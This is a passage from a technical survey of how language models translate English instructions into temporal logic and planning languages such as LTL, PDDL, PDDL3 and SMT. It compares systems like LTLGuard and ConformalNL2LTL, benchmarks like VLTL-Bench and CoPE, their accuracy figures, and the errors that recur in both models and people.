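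- While the model writes, a program called SynCode blocks tokens that the LTL grammar doesn't allow.
- A parser checks the finished formula and returns any error message to the model.
- A solver called BLACK checks whether all the formulas can be true together. If they can't, it returns an unsatisfiable core, a small subset that already contains the contradiction.

The researchers tested the first three on 70 requirements. Each cell below shows the percentage of formulas with valid syntax, followed by the percentage with the correct meaning.

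| Model | No help | Grammar in the prompt, SynCode | Grammar in the prompt, SynCode, parser feedback | SynCode, examples, parser feedback (no grammar in the prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.7 / 68.5 | 97.1 / 50.0 | 98.5 / 52.8 | 97.1 / 78.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 51.4 / 31.4 | 85.7 / 27.1 | 85.7 / 28.5 | 92.8 / 64.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0 / 7.1 | 15.7 / 5.7 | 42.8 / 7.1 | 78.5 / 40.0 |
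| Phi-3 Mini 4B | 47.1 / 24.2 | 55.7 / 15.7 | 65.7 / 13.0 | 91.4 / 64.2 |

Help with syntax made more formulas valid but did not make more of them correct. With the grammar and SynCode, Mistral-Nemo's share of valid formulas rose from 51.4% to 85.7%, while its share of correct formulas fell from 31.4% to 27.1%. Most of the improvement in correctness came from the retrieved examples.

The choice of examples is therefore important. On the 36 hard sentences from nl2spec, LTLGuard with the Qwen model scored 75%, but 15 of those sentences had the same structure as an example in the collection. After the researchers removed the overlapping examples, the score fell to 50%, or 63.9% if other plausible readings also count as correct. For the sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the reference formula begins with ¬(a ∧ b), meaning that at least one of the two is false. Without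 the matching example, the model wrote ¬a ∧ ¬b, meaning that both are false. When the formula stored with the example was changed, the model's translation changed to match. A team could therefore use examples to teach the system its own conventions, but an error in an example would also carry over into the translations.

The solver can catch errors that the parser can't. Andresel and colleagues gave LTLGuard three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The translation was

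G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request,

and BLACK correctly reported a contradiction. When they reworded the prohibition as "no request shall be granted", the model wrote G ¬request, which forbids requests altogether. BLACK again found a contradiction, this time between the mistranslation and F request. The unsatisfiable core points to the formulas involved, but a person has to decide whether the requirements or the translation are at fault.

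A mistranslation that contradicts nothing passes the check. For the kitchen sentence, the reversed formula ¬p2 U p1, which keeps the stove on until the robot enters, is satisfiable and would pass if it were the only requirement. The check can also miss real conflicts. In the example with "requests are never granted", one configuration translated all three requirements correctly but joined them with "or", which made the combined formula satisfiable. Because BLACK looked for infinite traces in these tests, it would also accept the patrol formula described earlier, which no finite plan can satisfy.

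A solver could also check an instruction against fixed safety rules, since an accurate translation of a dangerous instruction is still dangerous. Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, note that most existing work checks only whether a formula matches the sentence, not whether it complies with the system's safety restrictions.

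### Asking for help when the model is unsure

ConformalNL2LTL lets the user set a target, such as 95% correct translations, and requests help often enough to meet it. GPT-4o builds the formula piece by piece, without a separate lifting step. Each question gives it the sentence, the robot's skills and the formula so far, and it answers with the next operator or atomic proposition.

The system asks every question several times and uses the frequency of each answer as a measure of confidence. In one example from Sundarsingh and colleagues, five attempts produce p_red_box twice, p_red_package once, p_green_bottle once and one answer in an invalid format. The system discards the invalid answer and merges "package" with "box" because their meanings are similar. This leaves p_red_box with a frequency of 0.75 and p_green_bottle with 0.25.

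These frequencies aren't reliable probabilities, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The system therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples with known answers. Each calibration sentence gets a score, which is 1 minus the lowest frequency with which either GPT-4o or a second model, DeepSeek V3, gave the correct answer at any step. With 200 calibration sentences and a target of 95%, the threshold q is the 191st smallest score. For a new sentence, the system keeps every answer with a frequency of at least 1 − q. If q were 0.7, only p_red_box would remain and the system would continue. If q were 0.8, p_green_bottle would remain too, and the system would send the same question to DeepSeek. If more than one answer is on both models' lists, the user chooses.

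The guarantee is that the formula matches the sentence with at least the target probability. It depends on several assumptions:

- New sentences come from the same distribution as the calibration sentences, including the same interpretation of ambiguous ones.
- The number of attempts and the similarity threshold stay the same.
- The user picks the correct answer whenever it is among the options.

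It is also an average over sentences, so a system can meet a 95% target while always failing on one kind of sentence, if that kind is rare enough.

To test the method, Sundarsingh and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 calibration tasks and 20 test tasks from a set of 1,000 delivery and transport tasks. They also tested it, without recalibrating, on unfamiliar tasks such as relaying messages or answering questions. "Asked" is the percentage of formulas for which the system consulted the user at least once.

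| Target (%) | Familiar tasks: correct / asked (%) | Familiar tasks, no second model: correct / asked (%) | Unfamiliar tasks: correct / asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94.44 / 0 | 95.33 / 30 | 79.5 / 3.5 |
| 97 | 96.77 / 2.5 | 97 / 36 | 80.5 / 4 |
| 99 | 99.24 / 4 | 98.2 / 36.5 | 84.5 / 6 |

On familiar tasks the results are close to the targets, and the small shortfalls are no larger than one would expect with so few test sentences. The second model greatly reduces the number of questions the user is asked. On unfamiliar tasks, about a fifth of the translations failed when the target was 95%, but the system consulted the user on only 3.5% of them, so the user had no chance to correct most of the failures.

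Building formulas piece by piece, without any help and always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer, gave correct formulas 87.4% of the time on 182 tasks. Lang2LTL reached 82.87% with the researchers' examples and 53.53% with its original ones, while nl2spec reached 73.16% without a user's corrections.

Most of the language models' mistakes were misplaced parentheses. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o closed a parenthesis too early and wrote F(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument_3, which requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. Asking the same question repeatedly reveals such an error only if the answers vary. The models also invented nonsensical propositions in the right format, which a format check can't detect.

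### Rejecting doubtful formulas and comparing readings

Asking about individual pieces requires control over how the formula is built. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, instead add a filter that accepts or rejects the finished formula of any translator. It gives each formula a suspicion score based on two tests. In back-translation, one language model turns the formula back into English and another judges how well the result matches the original sentence. In repeated sampling, the translator tries the sentence several times, and the score rises as fewer of the formulas are logically equivalent. If four out of five agree, this part of the score is 0.2. (SELP, a planning system, also uses agreement among equivalent formulas, but to choose one by vote.)

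Repeated sampling misses an error that the translator makes every time, and back-translation may miss a confusion between strong and weak "until", because the English word fits both. On signal temporal logic formulas written by GPT-5.2, repeated sampling scored 0.655 and back-translation 0.634 at telling wrong formulas from correct ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scored about 0.87 on formulas that a different translator wrote in SpaTiaL, a language for spatial requirements.

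The filter sets its threshold using calibration sentences, whose correct formulas are known, and guarantees that the probability of a translation being both wrong and accepted is at most α. As with ConformalNL2LTL, this holds on average and only if new sentences resemble the calibration sentences. The filter also screens out unusual sentences before translation. The share of accepted formulas that are wrong can exceed α. Suppose a translator gets 20% of its formulas wrong and α is 5%. If the filter's score perfectly separated correct formulas from wrong ones, the filter could accept 85% of the formulas, and about 6% of those would be wrong. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the filter could accept only a random 25%, and 20% of those would be wrong. Both cases meet the limit because 5% of all the formulas are wrong and accepted.

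When a sentence is ambiguous, rejection only postpones the decision about what it means. LLMon, a tool for writing programs that monitor a running system, helps the user decide. In *The Power of Reframing Using LLMs in Synthesizing RV Monitors*, Cohen, Havelund and colleagues (2025) have a language model restate a description in several ways and write code for each version. The tool then searches for traces on which the versions give different results and describes the differences in words, so that the user can choose. For the kitchen sentence, a useful question would be whether the robot may check the window from the hall. The user can answer it without knowing temporal logic, but the tool can only compare readings that the model has produced.

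## How accurate the translations are

Published accuracy figures for translating English into temporal logic range from under 50% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers ask the systems to translate and how they judge correctness.

### Ways to score a translation

The simplest measure, exact match, compares a formula with a reference answer character by character. It counts a correct formula as wrong if it is written differently, such as ¬F p instead of G ¬p. Many recent studies therefore test logical equivalence, using a program such as Spot to check whether the same traces satisfy both formulas. Studies can also evaluate the formula on example traces, some of which satisfy the requirement and some of which violate it, or have a person judge whether the formula captures the meaning of the sentence.

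For example, suppose the instruction "Don't enter the kitchen until the stove is off" has the reference formula ¬in_kitchen U ¬stove_on and two example traces. In the satisfying trace, the robot waits outside until the stove goes off, then enters. In the violating trace, the robot starts in the kitchen with the stove on. The measures would score two other formulas as follows.

| Measure | (¬in_kitchen W ¬stove_on) ∧ F ¬stove_on | ¬in_kitchen W ¬stove_on |
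|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong |
| Logical equivalence | correct | wrong |
| Two example traces | correct | correct |
| Human judgement | correct | depends on the judge |

Without the part that begins with F, the formula also accepts a trace in which the stove stays on and the robot never enters. Neither example trace tests this case. A judge who thinks the speaker didn't require the stove to be turned off would prefer this formula to the reference.

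Equivalence checking can also fail a correct translation because it uses different proposition names. This is partly why *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers a logic about what groups of agents can achieve, rejects the method. It counts exact matches and has a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judge the remaining formulas. The judge is not one of the models under test, but it may miss the same fine distinctions as they do.

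Plans are finite, but equivalence checkers such as Spot normally work with infinite traces. Strong and weak "next" mean the same thing on infinite traces, so the check can't detect when a model confuses them. It also treats GF p and FG p as different, although they are equivalent on finite traces. Scores based on this check therefore only approximate accuracy in LTLf.

### Testing each step separately

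VLTL-Bench, a benchmark by English and colleagues, covers three environments: a warehouse, traffic-light control, and search and rescue. Each has about 7,400 examples, which a program creates by filling 43 templates with actions and objects. Thirty-six of the templates come from nl2spec's hard sentences. Andresel and colleagues point out that only the expert's intended reading of those sentences counts as correct. Every example includes the correct lifted sentence, grounding and formula, plus one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

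The table shows the best result for each step, in percent, and the end-to-end scores of NL2TL, the most accurate of the three systems tested.

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting (average overlap with the correct phrases) | 94.4 | 96.6 | 93.1 |
| Translating correctly lifted sentences | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grounding a single proposition | 82.3 | 69.5 | 34.4 |
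| Grounding all propositions in a sentence | 68.6 | 51.4 | 13.0 |
| End to end | 54.4 | 60.1 | 46.2 |

NL2TL's fine-tuned T5 model got the perfect translation scores. The benchmark's training and test sentences come from the same 43 templates, so these scores show that a small model can learn a fixed set of sentence forms, but they are little evidence of how well it translates new ones. GPT-4.1-mini, given a few examples in nl2spec's prompt, scored between 88.4% and 91.6%.

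Grounding is hardest in Warehouse because the sentences describe objects indirectly. "Drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock), and a "glass for alcoholic beverage" is a wine_glass. English and colleagues tried one prompt with nine examples from all three environments and another with three examples and a description of the relevant environment. But the description in their appendix lists only the actions and object types, not the objects' names, so a model had to guess that the long chair was named "bench". Real robot software could supply the names, so models could probably do better than 13.0%. The models tested were also small and date from 2025 or earlier: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

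The end-to-end scores are harder to explain. A formula with a wrong proposition is almost never equivalent to the reference, so the Warehouse score should be at most about 13%, but it is 46.2%. The traffic-light score also exceeds the best grounding score.

These end-to-end scores probably measure behaviour on the example traces, not equivalence. In a separate test, English and colleagues counted the formulas that gave the right answer on both traces. Of the nine end-to-end scores (three systems in three environments), eight are identical to the results of this trace test, and the ninth is 60.1% in one table and 60.8% in the other. The trace test started from correctly lifted sentences, so the end-to-end scores may also leave out lifting errors.

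Two traces can easily let a wrong grounding pass. One Warehouse requirement is that the robot must always be delivering the bench, idling or searching for the wine glass:

G(deliver(bench, loading_dock) ∨ idle ∨ search(wine_glass)).

Suppose the robot idles throughout the satisfying trace and does none of these things at one step of the violating trace. A formula with deliver(chair, loading_dock) and search(cup) classifies both traces correctly, even though two of its three propositions are wrong.

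This seems to have happened often. The 46.2% comes from the prompt with nine examples, and with that prompt no model completely grounded more than 7.8% of Warehouse sentences. If both tests used the same groundings, more than four in five of the formulas that passed contained a wrong proposition. Part of the gap could also come from a grounding score that was too strict, for example one that rejected harmless spelling differences. English and colleagues suggest testing formulas on traces instead of comparing them with a reference formula. That would need many more traces per formula, including some in which each proposition alone decides the result.

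### Results with models from 2026

There are published results for 2026 models on VLTL-Bench's lifted sentences, but apparently none on its grounding or end-to-end tasks. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) gave five models 42 of the lifted sentences and scored the answers by their equivalence to the reference formulas. They also built a harder benchmark of 1,475 formulas. A program generated random formulas and converted them into stiff but exact English, which three language models then paraphrased. The scores below are for prompts that include examples.

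| Model | VLTL-Bench lifted sentences (%) | New benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.19 | 68.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.81 | 66.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.81 | 59.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.05 | 46.73 |
| Mistral Medium | 66.67 | 53.53 |

Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 on VLTL-Bench is only one sentence out of 42. More surprisingly, all five models scored far below the much smaller T5. Part of this gap may come from differing conventions, which a fine-tuned model can learn from its benchmark but a general-purpose model has to guess. For example, VLTL-Bench has a requirement about avoiding a gas leak after a request for assistance. Its reference formula begins with G, although the sentence doesn't contain "always". In Bayat and colleagues' prompt, one example translates "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" as prop_1 → G prop_2, without a G at the front.

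On the new benchmark, accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Bayat and colleagues used regression to separate the effects of several measures of complexity. An increase of one standard deviation in the size of the formula's automaton more than halved the odds of a correct translation. The length of the English sentence made little difference. Some of the random formulas nest up to nine temporal operators, which makes them much more complicated than anything a person would normally ask of a planner.

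The paraphrases contained many errors. After the test, the researchers reviewed every paraphrase that no model had translated correctly. They rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points. They did not review paraphrases with at least one translation scored as correct, so some errors may remain.

Bayat and colleagues also replaced the placeholders with coloured regions that a robot can visit. Claude Opus 4.7 then translated 48.37% of the requirements correctly. Bayat and colleagues attribute the lower score to the need for grounding, but colour names are easy to match to regions. GPT-5.4-mini had also reworded these sentences to sound more natural, which may have lowered the score by changing what some of them meant.

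The newest models with results are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) ran each once on three benchmarks to compare them with small models that can run on a robot. Their own system is a classifier that builds a formula by choosing from fixed options. All scores are percentages of formulas equivalent to the reference.

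| System | Robot instructions (678) | Unfamiliar formula structures (1,992) | Mine rover commands (599) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Schön and colleagues' classifier | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Best small model without fine-tuning | 57.5 | 38.0 | 33.7 |

The robot instructions come from the ConformalNL2LTL dataset, and the unfamiliar structures come from Bayat and colleagues' data. Every system received a list of candidate propositions, which made grounding much easier than it is in VLTL-Bench. The mine rover commands combine only eleven pattern families, and the prompts for the two cloud models included rules and examples.

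The column for unfamiliar structures best shows how well the models translate new requirements, because no test formula arranges its operators in the same way as a training formula. Fine-tuned language models scored between 40.0% and 52.2% on these formulas, compared with T5's 100% on familiar templates. The two cloud models did better but still got about a quarter of them wrong.

Large benchmarks do not always include current models. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses 218,871 requirements from thirteen domains, but compares its system with the older models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

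### Fifteen requirements from real documents

Most of these benchmarks use sentences generated from formulas or templates. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) instead uses 15 requirements from PURE, a collection of public software requirements documents. The study appeared in August 2026, but the six models it tested date from 2025. Each model translated every requirement in five separate sessions, giving 450 formulas. The models had to invent propositions, so the researchers judged the formulas by hand, using their own translations as a guide.

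They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k formulas is correct. If c of n formulas are correct, it is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five formulas, pass@1 is the share that are correct, and pass@5 is 1 if any of them is. Self-consistency is the share of pairs among the five formulas that are identical apart from proposition names and unnecessary parentheses.

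| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5-mini | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

A high pass@5 helps only someone who can pick out the correct formula. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate on a single attempt but the least consistent, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways.

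The researchers' own difficulty ratings were a poor guide to the results. All 30 translations of one "hard" requirement were correct, because its wording follows the structure of an "until" formula closely. A requirement rated "medium" had the lowest score, with 17% of its translations correct. It allows a manual override except under two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

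where a means that a certain automatic mode is active, e and h stand for the two conditions, and p means that the override is permitted. This says when the override must be permitted, but never forbids it. If EMCON is active, the left side is false, so the formula is true whether or not p is. The prohibition would be G((e ∨ h) → ¬p).

The other requirement that was often mistranslated was that only the user who started a call may talk, while the others may only listen. Most of the formulas covered one of these roles and left out the other, and only 27% were correct.

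These two requirements account for about 40% of the wrong formulas. The average pass@1 over all 15 requirements is about 75%, but without these two it would be 83%. Treating the 15 as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 90%, but Newcomb and Ochoa chose them to cover different patterns and levels of difficulty. The study is good evidence that capable models can translate many real requirements and still fail repeatedly on a short one. It is not enough to rank the models, since GPT 5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro Preview by only one or two formulas out of 75.

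Judging by hand adds further uncertainty. Newcomb and Ochoa report no measure of agreement between judges. Their list of errors includes faults of style, such as defining a proposition and never using it, and they say they accepted no formula with a fault on the list. A model could therefore lose credit for a logically correct formula.

### Recurring errors

The same few distinctions cause trouble in study after study. The table gives a simple example of each.

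| Distinction | Requirement | Intended formula | Mistranslation | Effect of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of "always" | If the alarm sounds, the robot must stand still | G(alarm → still) | alarm → still | Applies only to the initial state |
| Strict or inclusive "before" | Back up the data before deleting anything | ¬delete W (backup ∧ ¬delete) | ¬delete W backup | Allows both at the same step |
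| "Until" or "unless" | Keep waiting unless the door opens | waiting W open | waiting U open | Requires the door to open |
| Missing "next" | After each request, report at the next step | G(request → X report) | G(request → report) | Requires the report one step too early |
| Invented proposition | Never enter the kitchen | G ¬in_kitchen | G ¬kitchen_entered | Accepts every plan |

A missing G is easy to overlook. Newcomb and Ochoa accepted all 30 translations of one requirement, but the GPT 5.2 formula they print for it, (f ∨ ¬a) → X e, has no G. As printed, the formula applies only at the first step, whereas requirements on software usually apply the whole time it runs.

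Benchmarks can count a careful translation of "before" or "after" as wrong. One example in Bayat and colleagues' prompt translates "Eventually prop_1 holds, and after that eventually prop_2 holds" as F(prop_1 ∧ F prop_2), which allows both to become true at the same step. The strict formula F(prop_1 ∧ X F prop_2) is arguably closer to "after that", but it would count as wrong because it isn't equivalent to the reference. Similarly, Schön and colleagues use strong "until" for instructions to avoid a place until something happens, whereas an older collection of patterns that they adapted uses weak "until".

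Language models sometimes add a "next" operator (X) where it isn't needed and sometimes omit one that is. GPT 5-mini's formula for the manual override has an X that delays permission by one step, although the requirement, as Newcomb and Ochoa describe it, doesn't call for a delay.

An invented proposition can be the most dangerous error in a prohibition. If no state makes kitchen_entered true, every plan satisfies G ¬kitchen_entered, even one that enters the kitchen. The same mistake is less dangerous in a goal such as F kitchen_entered, because no plan can satisfy it and someone will notice. A program can catch invented names by checking them against the domain's list of propositions, but not when the model writes that list. In the PURE study, some models defined one proposition for a successful connection and another for an unsuccessful one, instead of negating the first. Unless another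 formula rules it out, a solver can make both true at once.

Errors with operators seem to be only part of the problem, judging by Newcomb and Ochoa's counts. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), followed by badly formulated propositions (29), formulas that could be true when the requirement was violated (23) and missing temporal operators (18). A formula could have more than one error.

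### How people misread the same logic

People make many of these mistakes too. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) collected trial questions from 90 students and then tested three more groups on short formulas about coloured lights or a toy locomotive.

| Group | Errors translating English into LTL | Errors translating LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
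| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was to leave out a G ("always") or, less often, to add one that didn't belong. This happened in 64 of 398 answers. Some participants assumed that the right side of an implication refers to the next step, so they saw no need for X. Others wrote G(red) U ¬red for a light that stays on until it goes off. If the light is on at the start, no trace satisfies this formula, because G(red) would require the light to stay on forever.

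Participants had more trouble reading "until" than writing it. When translating formulas into English, about half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud read U as weak "until". Some participants also believed that the first condition has to become false once the second is true.

These error rates can't be compared directly with those of language models. The participants worked with a few propositions whose names they already knew, so they had little chance to make the proposition errors that were common in the PURE study. Scoring in the surveys, as in the benchmarks, penalizes reasonable alternatives. In the group of 57 participants, 18 of the 285 formulas were correct for a different reading of the sentence but still counted as errors. For example, some students took "Blue will turn on" to require that the light be off first.

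The reading errors matter for any system that relies on a person to approve a translation. Bayat and colleagues' system converts the formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm the result. But it renders p U q as "p holds until q holds", so a user who takes "until" in the weak sense could unknowingly approve a requirement that q must happen.

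## The same constraints written in PDDL, PDDL3, LTL and SMT

A language model that formalizes a whole task has to write the actions, the initial state and the goal as well as the constraints, and an error in any of them can ruin the plan. Huang and colleagues built CoPE (Constrained Planning Environments), a benchmark that has models write the same constraints in several languages and scores the final plan. The first version, from October 2025, covered plain PDDL, LTL and SMT, and the July 2026 revision added PDDL3.

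SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers look for values that make a set of logical and numerical conditions true. To plan with one, a program creates variables for every step, adds conditions linking each step to the next, and extracts the plan from the values the solver finds.

In one CoPE task, an agent starts in a kitchen with a pantry to the east and a corridor to the west. Its goal is to take a coin from the pantry, with the added constraint that it must visit the corridor before the pantry.

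| Language | The constraint |
|---|---|
| PDDL | three new predicates, plus a precondition and a conditional effect for the "move" action |
| PDDL3 | (sometime-before (at pantry) (at corridor)) |
| LTL | ¬pantry U corridor |
| SMT | for every step i, if the agent is in the pantry at i, it is in the corridor at some step before i |

The correct PDDL3 version is the second shortest, after LTL. But if a language model swaps the constraint's two arguments, the file is still valid, and the planner sends the agent straight to the pantry without reporting an error.

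### How CoPE works

CoPE has 100 Blocksworld problems with 2 to 15 blocks and 100 problems with 3 to 11 rooms from the game CoinCollector. CoinCollector has only two actions, moving and taking. In the original game, the agent discovers the rooms as it goes, but CoPE describes the whole map in advance.

Huang and colleagues wrote 100 constraints by hand for each domain, along with PDDL files that express them correctly. In the experiments, they paired each constraint with one suitable problem. The constraints fall into four categories, which the table illustrates using the problem of reversing a stack with a red block on a blue one.

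| Category | Example | Effect on the original four-action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | All three blocks start on the table | two actions are enough |
| Goal | All three blocks should end up on the table | two actions are enough |
| Action | Whoever moves red must move yellow immediately afterwards | the plan needs six actions |
| State | No stack may ever be more than one block high | no plan exists |

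A constraint that fits several categories goes into the first one in this order, so "state" contains only constraints that fit none of the other three. As the first two examples show, a constraint can also make a task easier, which may be why some weak models score slightly higher with constraints than without.

The models work in two settings. In the "generate" setting, a model writes the whole description at once, including the constraint. In the "edit" setting, it first writes the description without the constraint and then edits it to add the constraint. Either setting can include revision, where the model gets up to three attempts to fix its files using error messages.

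A heuristic-search planner finds plans from plain PDDL files, while PDDL3 files first go through the compiler TCORE. For SMT, the language model writes a Python program that calls the solver Z3 and allows up to 100 steps. For LTL, a program joins all the formulas and searches for an infinite sequence that satisfies them and ends in a repeating loop.

VAL then executes every plan, including those from direct planning, against the human-written PDDL. Correctness is the percentage of plans that pass.

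A plan can pass by luck even if the model ignored the constraint. In the seven-block problem with the rule against stacking block1 on block2, the planner has to move block1 out of the way. If it puts block1 on the table, the plan passes whether or not the model wrote the rule down. Huang and colleagues checked 20 samples and found no such cases. If that was 20 in total, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. *LexiCon* (2025), another benchmark, reduces this risk by using only constraints that rule out every optimal plan for the unconstrained problem.

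### What one added sentence does

The first table covers Blocksworld in the generate setting without revision. Each cell shows the percentage correct without a constraint, then with one. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Direct planning | PDDL | PDDL3 | SMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98 / 59 | 97 / 60 | 95 / 58 | 42 / 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 / 54 | 69 / 40 | 61 / 29 | 2 / 0 |
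| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 / 48 | 65 / 39 | 71 / 39 | 4 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-thinking | 47 / 8 | 69 / 21 | 49 / 9 | 0 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 / 27 | 39 / 11 | 64 / 9 | 1 / 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 / 28 | 16 / 16 | 35 / 12 | 0 / 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 / 2 | 4 / 6 | 5 / 2 | 0 / 2 |

The CoinCollector results also include LTL, which Huang and colleagues tested on only some of the problems.

| Model | Direct planning | PDDL | PDDL3 | SMT | LTL |
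|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 93 / 57 | 90 / 52 | 93 / 48 | 75 / 40 | 97 / 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 / 49 | 65 / 26 | 54 / 21 | 45 / 23 | 100 / 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 84 / 48 | 52 / 23 | 50 / 24 | 36 / 24 | 95 / 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-thinking | 76 / 38 | 68 / 30 | 24 / 8 | 30 / 14 | 82 / 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 / 38 | 64 / 24 | 13 / 8 | 42 / 23 | 74 / 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 / 52 | 45 / 20 | 24 / 8 | 29 / 18 | 0 / 7 |
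| Qwen2.5-32B | 79 / 36 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 7 | 18 / 11 |

Adding a one-sentence constraint often halves correctness. Huang and colleagues report a drop of around 30% for Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model they tested, but this approximate figure covers quite different results. With direct planning, its scores fall by about 40% in both domains, while with plain PDDL, editing and revision on Blocksworld, they fall only from 97% to 76%. None of the models is among the strongest of 2026, so these figures are better evidence of the tasks' relative difficulty than of what the best systems can do now.

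Small differences in these tables mean little. Without a constraint, the printed prompts for the generate setting and the first step of the edit setting are the same, so their scores should differ only by chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, writing PDDL3 for CoinCollector, scored 50% and 63%.

Direct planning did better than formalizing overall, but the result depended on the domain and on how much help the formalizer got. With editing and revision, plain PDDL beat direct planning on constrained Blocksworld problems for five of the seven models, including Gemini, which scored 76% with PDDL and 59% with direct planning. On CoinCollector, direct planning was ahead for six models and tied for Gemini. A CoinCollector plan is a short walk through a map, which is easy to write directly, whereas a formalizer has to describe every room and door.

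Plain PDDL did far better than SMT on Blocksworld. One likely reason is that in PDDL, anything an action doesn't mention stays the same. In SMT, the language model has to state this for every proposition, and a single omission lets blocks move without any action. The difference was smaller on CoinCollector, which has much less to keep track of. When models generated the description and then revised it, SMT beat plain PDDL on constrained problems for five of the seven models.

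### Fifty blocks and meaningless names

Two variants of Blocksworld make the tasks harder in other ways. One uses 50 blocks in every problem. The other replaces all the meaningful names with placeholders, so the rule about block1 becomes "Do not perform action3 with object1 and object2." The table again shows percentages without and with a constraint, and its PDDL columns are for the edit setting without revision.

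| Model | 50 blocks, direct planning | 50 blocks, PDDL | Renamed, direct planning | Renamed, PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97 / 42 | 71 / 43 | 88 / 25 | 100 / 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44 / 31 | 41 / 19 | 24 / 15 | 82 / 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 68 / 25 | 26 / 24 | 33 / 12 | 99 / 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-thinking | 4 / 2 | 49 / 27 | 1 / 1 | 99 / 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 / 8 | 28 / 12 | 11 / 15 | 66 / 15 |
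| Qwen3-32B | 4 / 3 | 7 / 5 | 10 / 4 | 84 / 27 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 95 / 18 |

SMT scored close to zero on both variants.

Huang and colleagues conclude that formalizing scales better than direct planning, at least until a constraint is added. This holds for most of the models, but not for the two that did best at direct planning with 50 blocks. Gemini's direct planning score hardly changed from ordinary Blocksworld (98% to 97%), while its PDDL score fell from 97% to 71%. The score of DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode also fell proportionally more when it wrote PDDL. A formalizer has to copy the position of every block into the problem file, and one wrong line can invalidate the plan.

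*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* reports a similar weakness in tasks whose actions take time and can overlap. As the tasks grew from 5 to 100 actions, direct planning fell from 96% to 5%. Formalizing in PDDL 2.1, the version that introduced durations, started at 13% and fell to zero.

With renamed vocabulary and no constraint, formalizing had a clear advantage. Some of this advantage must come from something other than the names, because meaningless names shouldn't make a task easier, yet Qwen2.5-32B scored 3% on ordinary Blocksworld in the same setting and 95% on the renamed version. The renamed descriptions probably state the rules more explicitly, which would help a model that has to turn them into preconditions and effects.

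Constraints removed most of that advantage. Gemini scored 55% and every other model scored 33% or less. After renaming, a model can no longer use general knowledge about stacks to guess how to enforce a height limit, and has to work it out from the predicates alone.

### Why PDDL3 didn't help

Huang and colleagues report that generating PDDL3 was consistently worse than generating plain PDDL, and that PDDL3 did worst on state constraints. They had expected it to do well, particularly on state constraints, because it has operators made for expressing constraints. They attribute the gap to more syntax and compilation errors, and suggest that PDDL3 is too rare in the models' training data.

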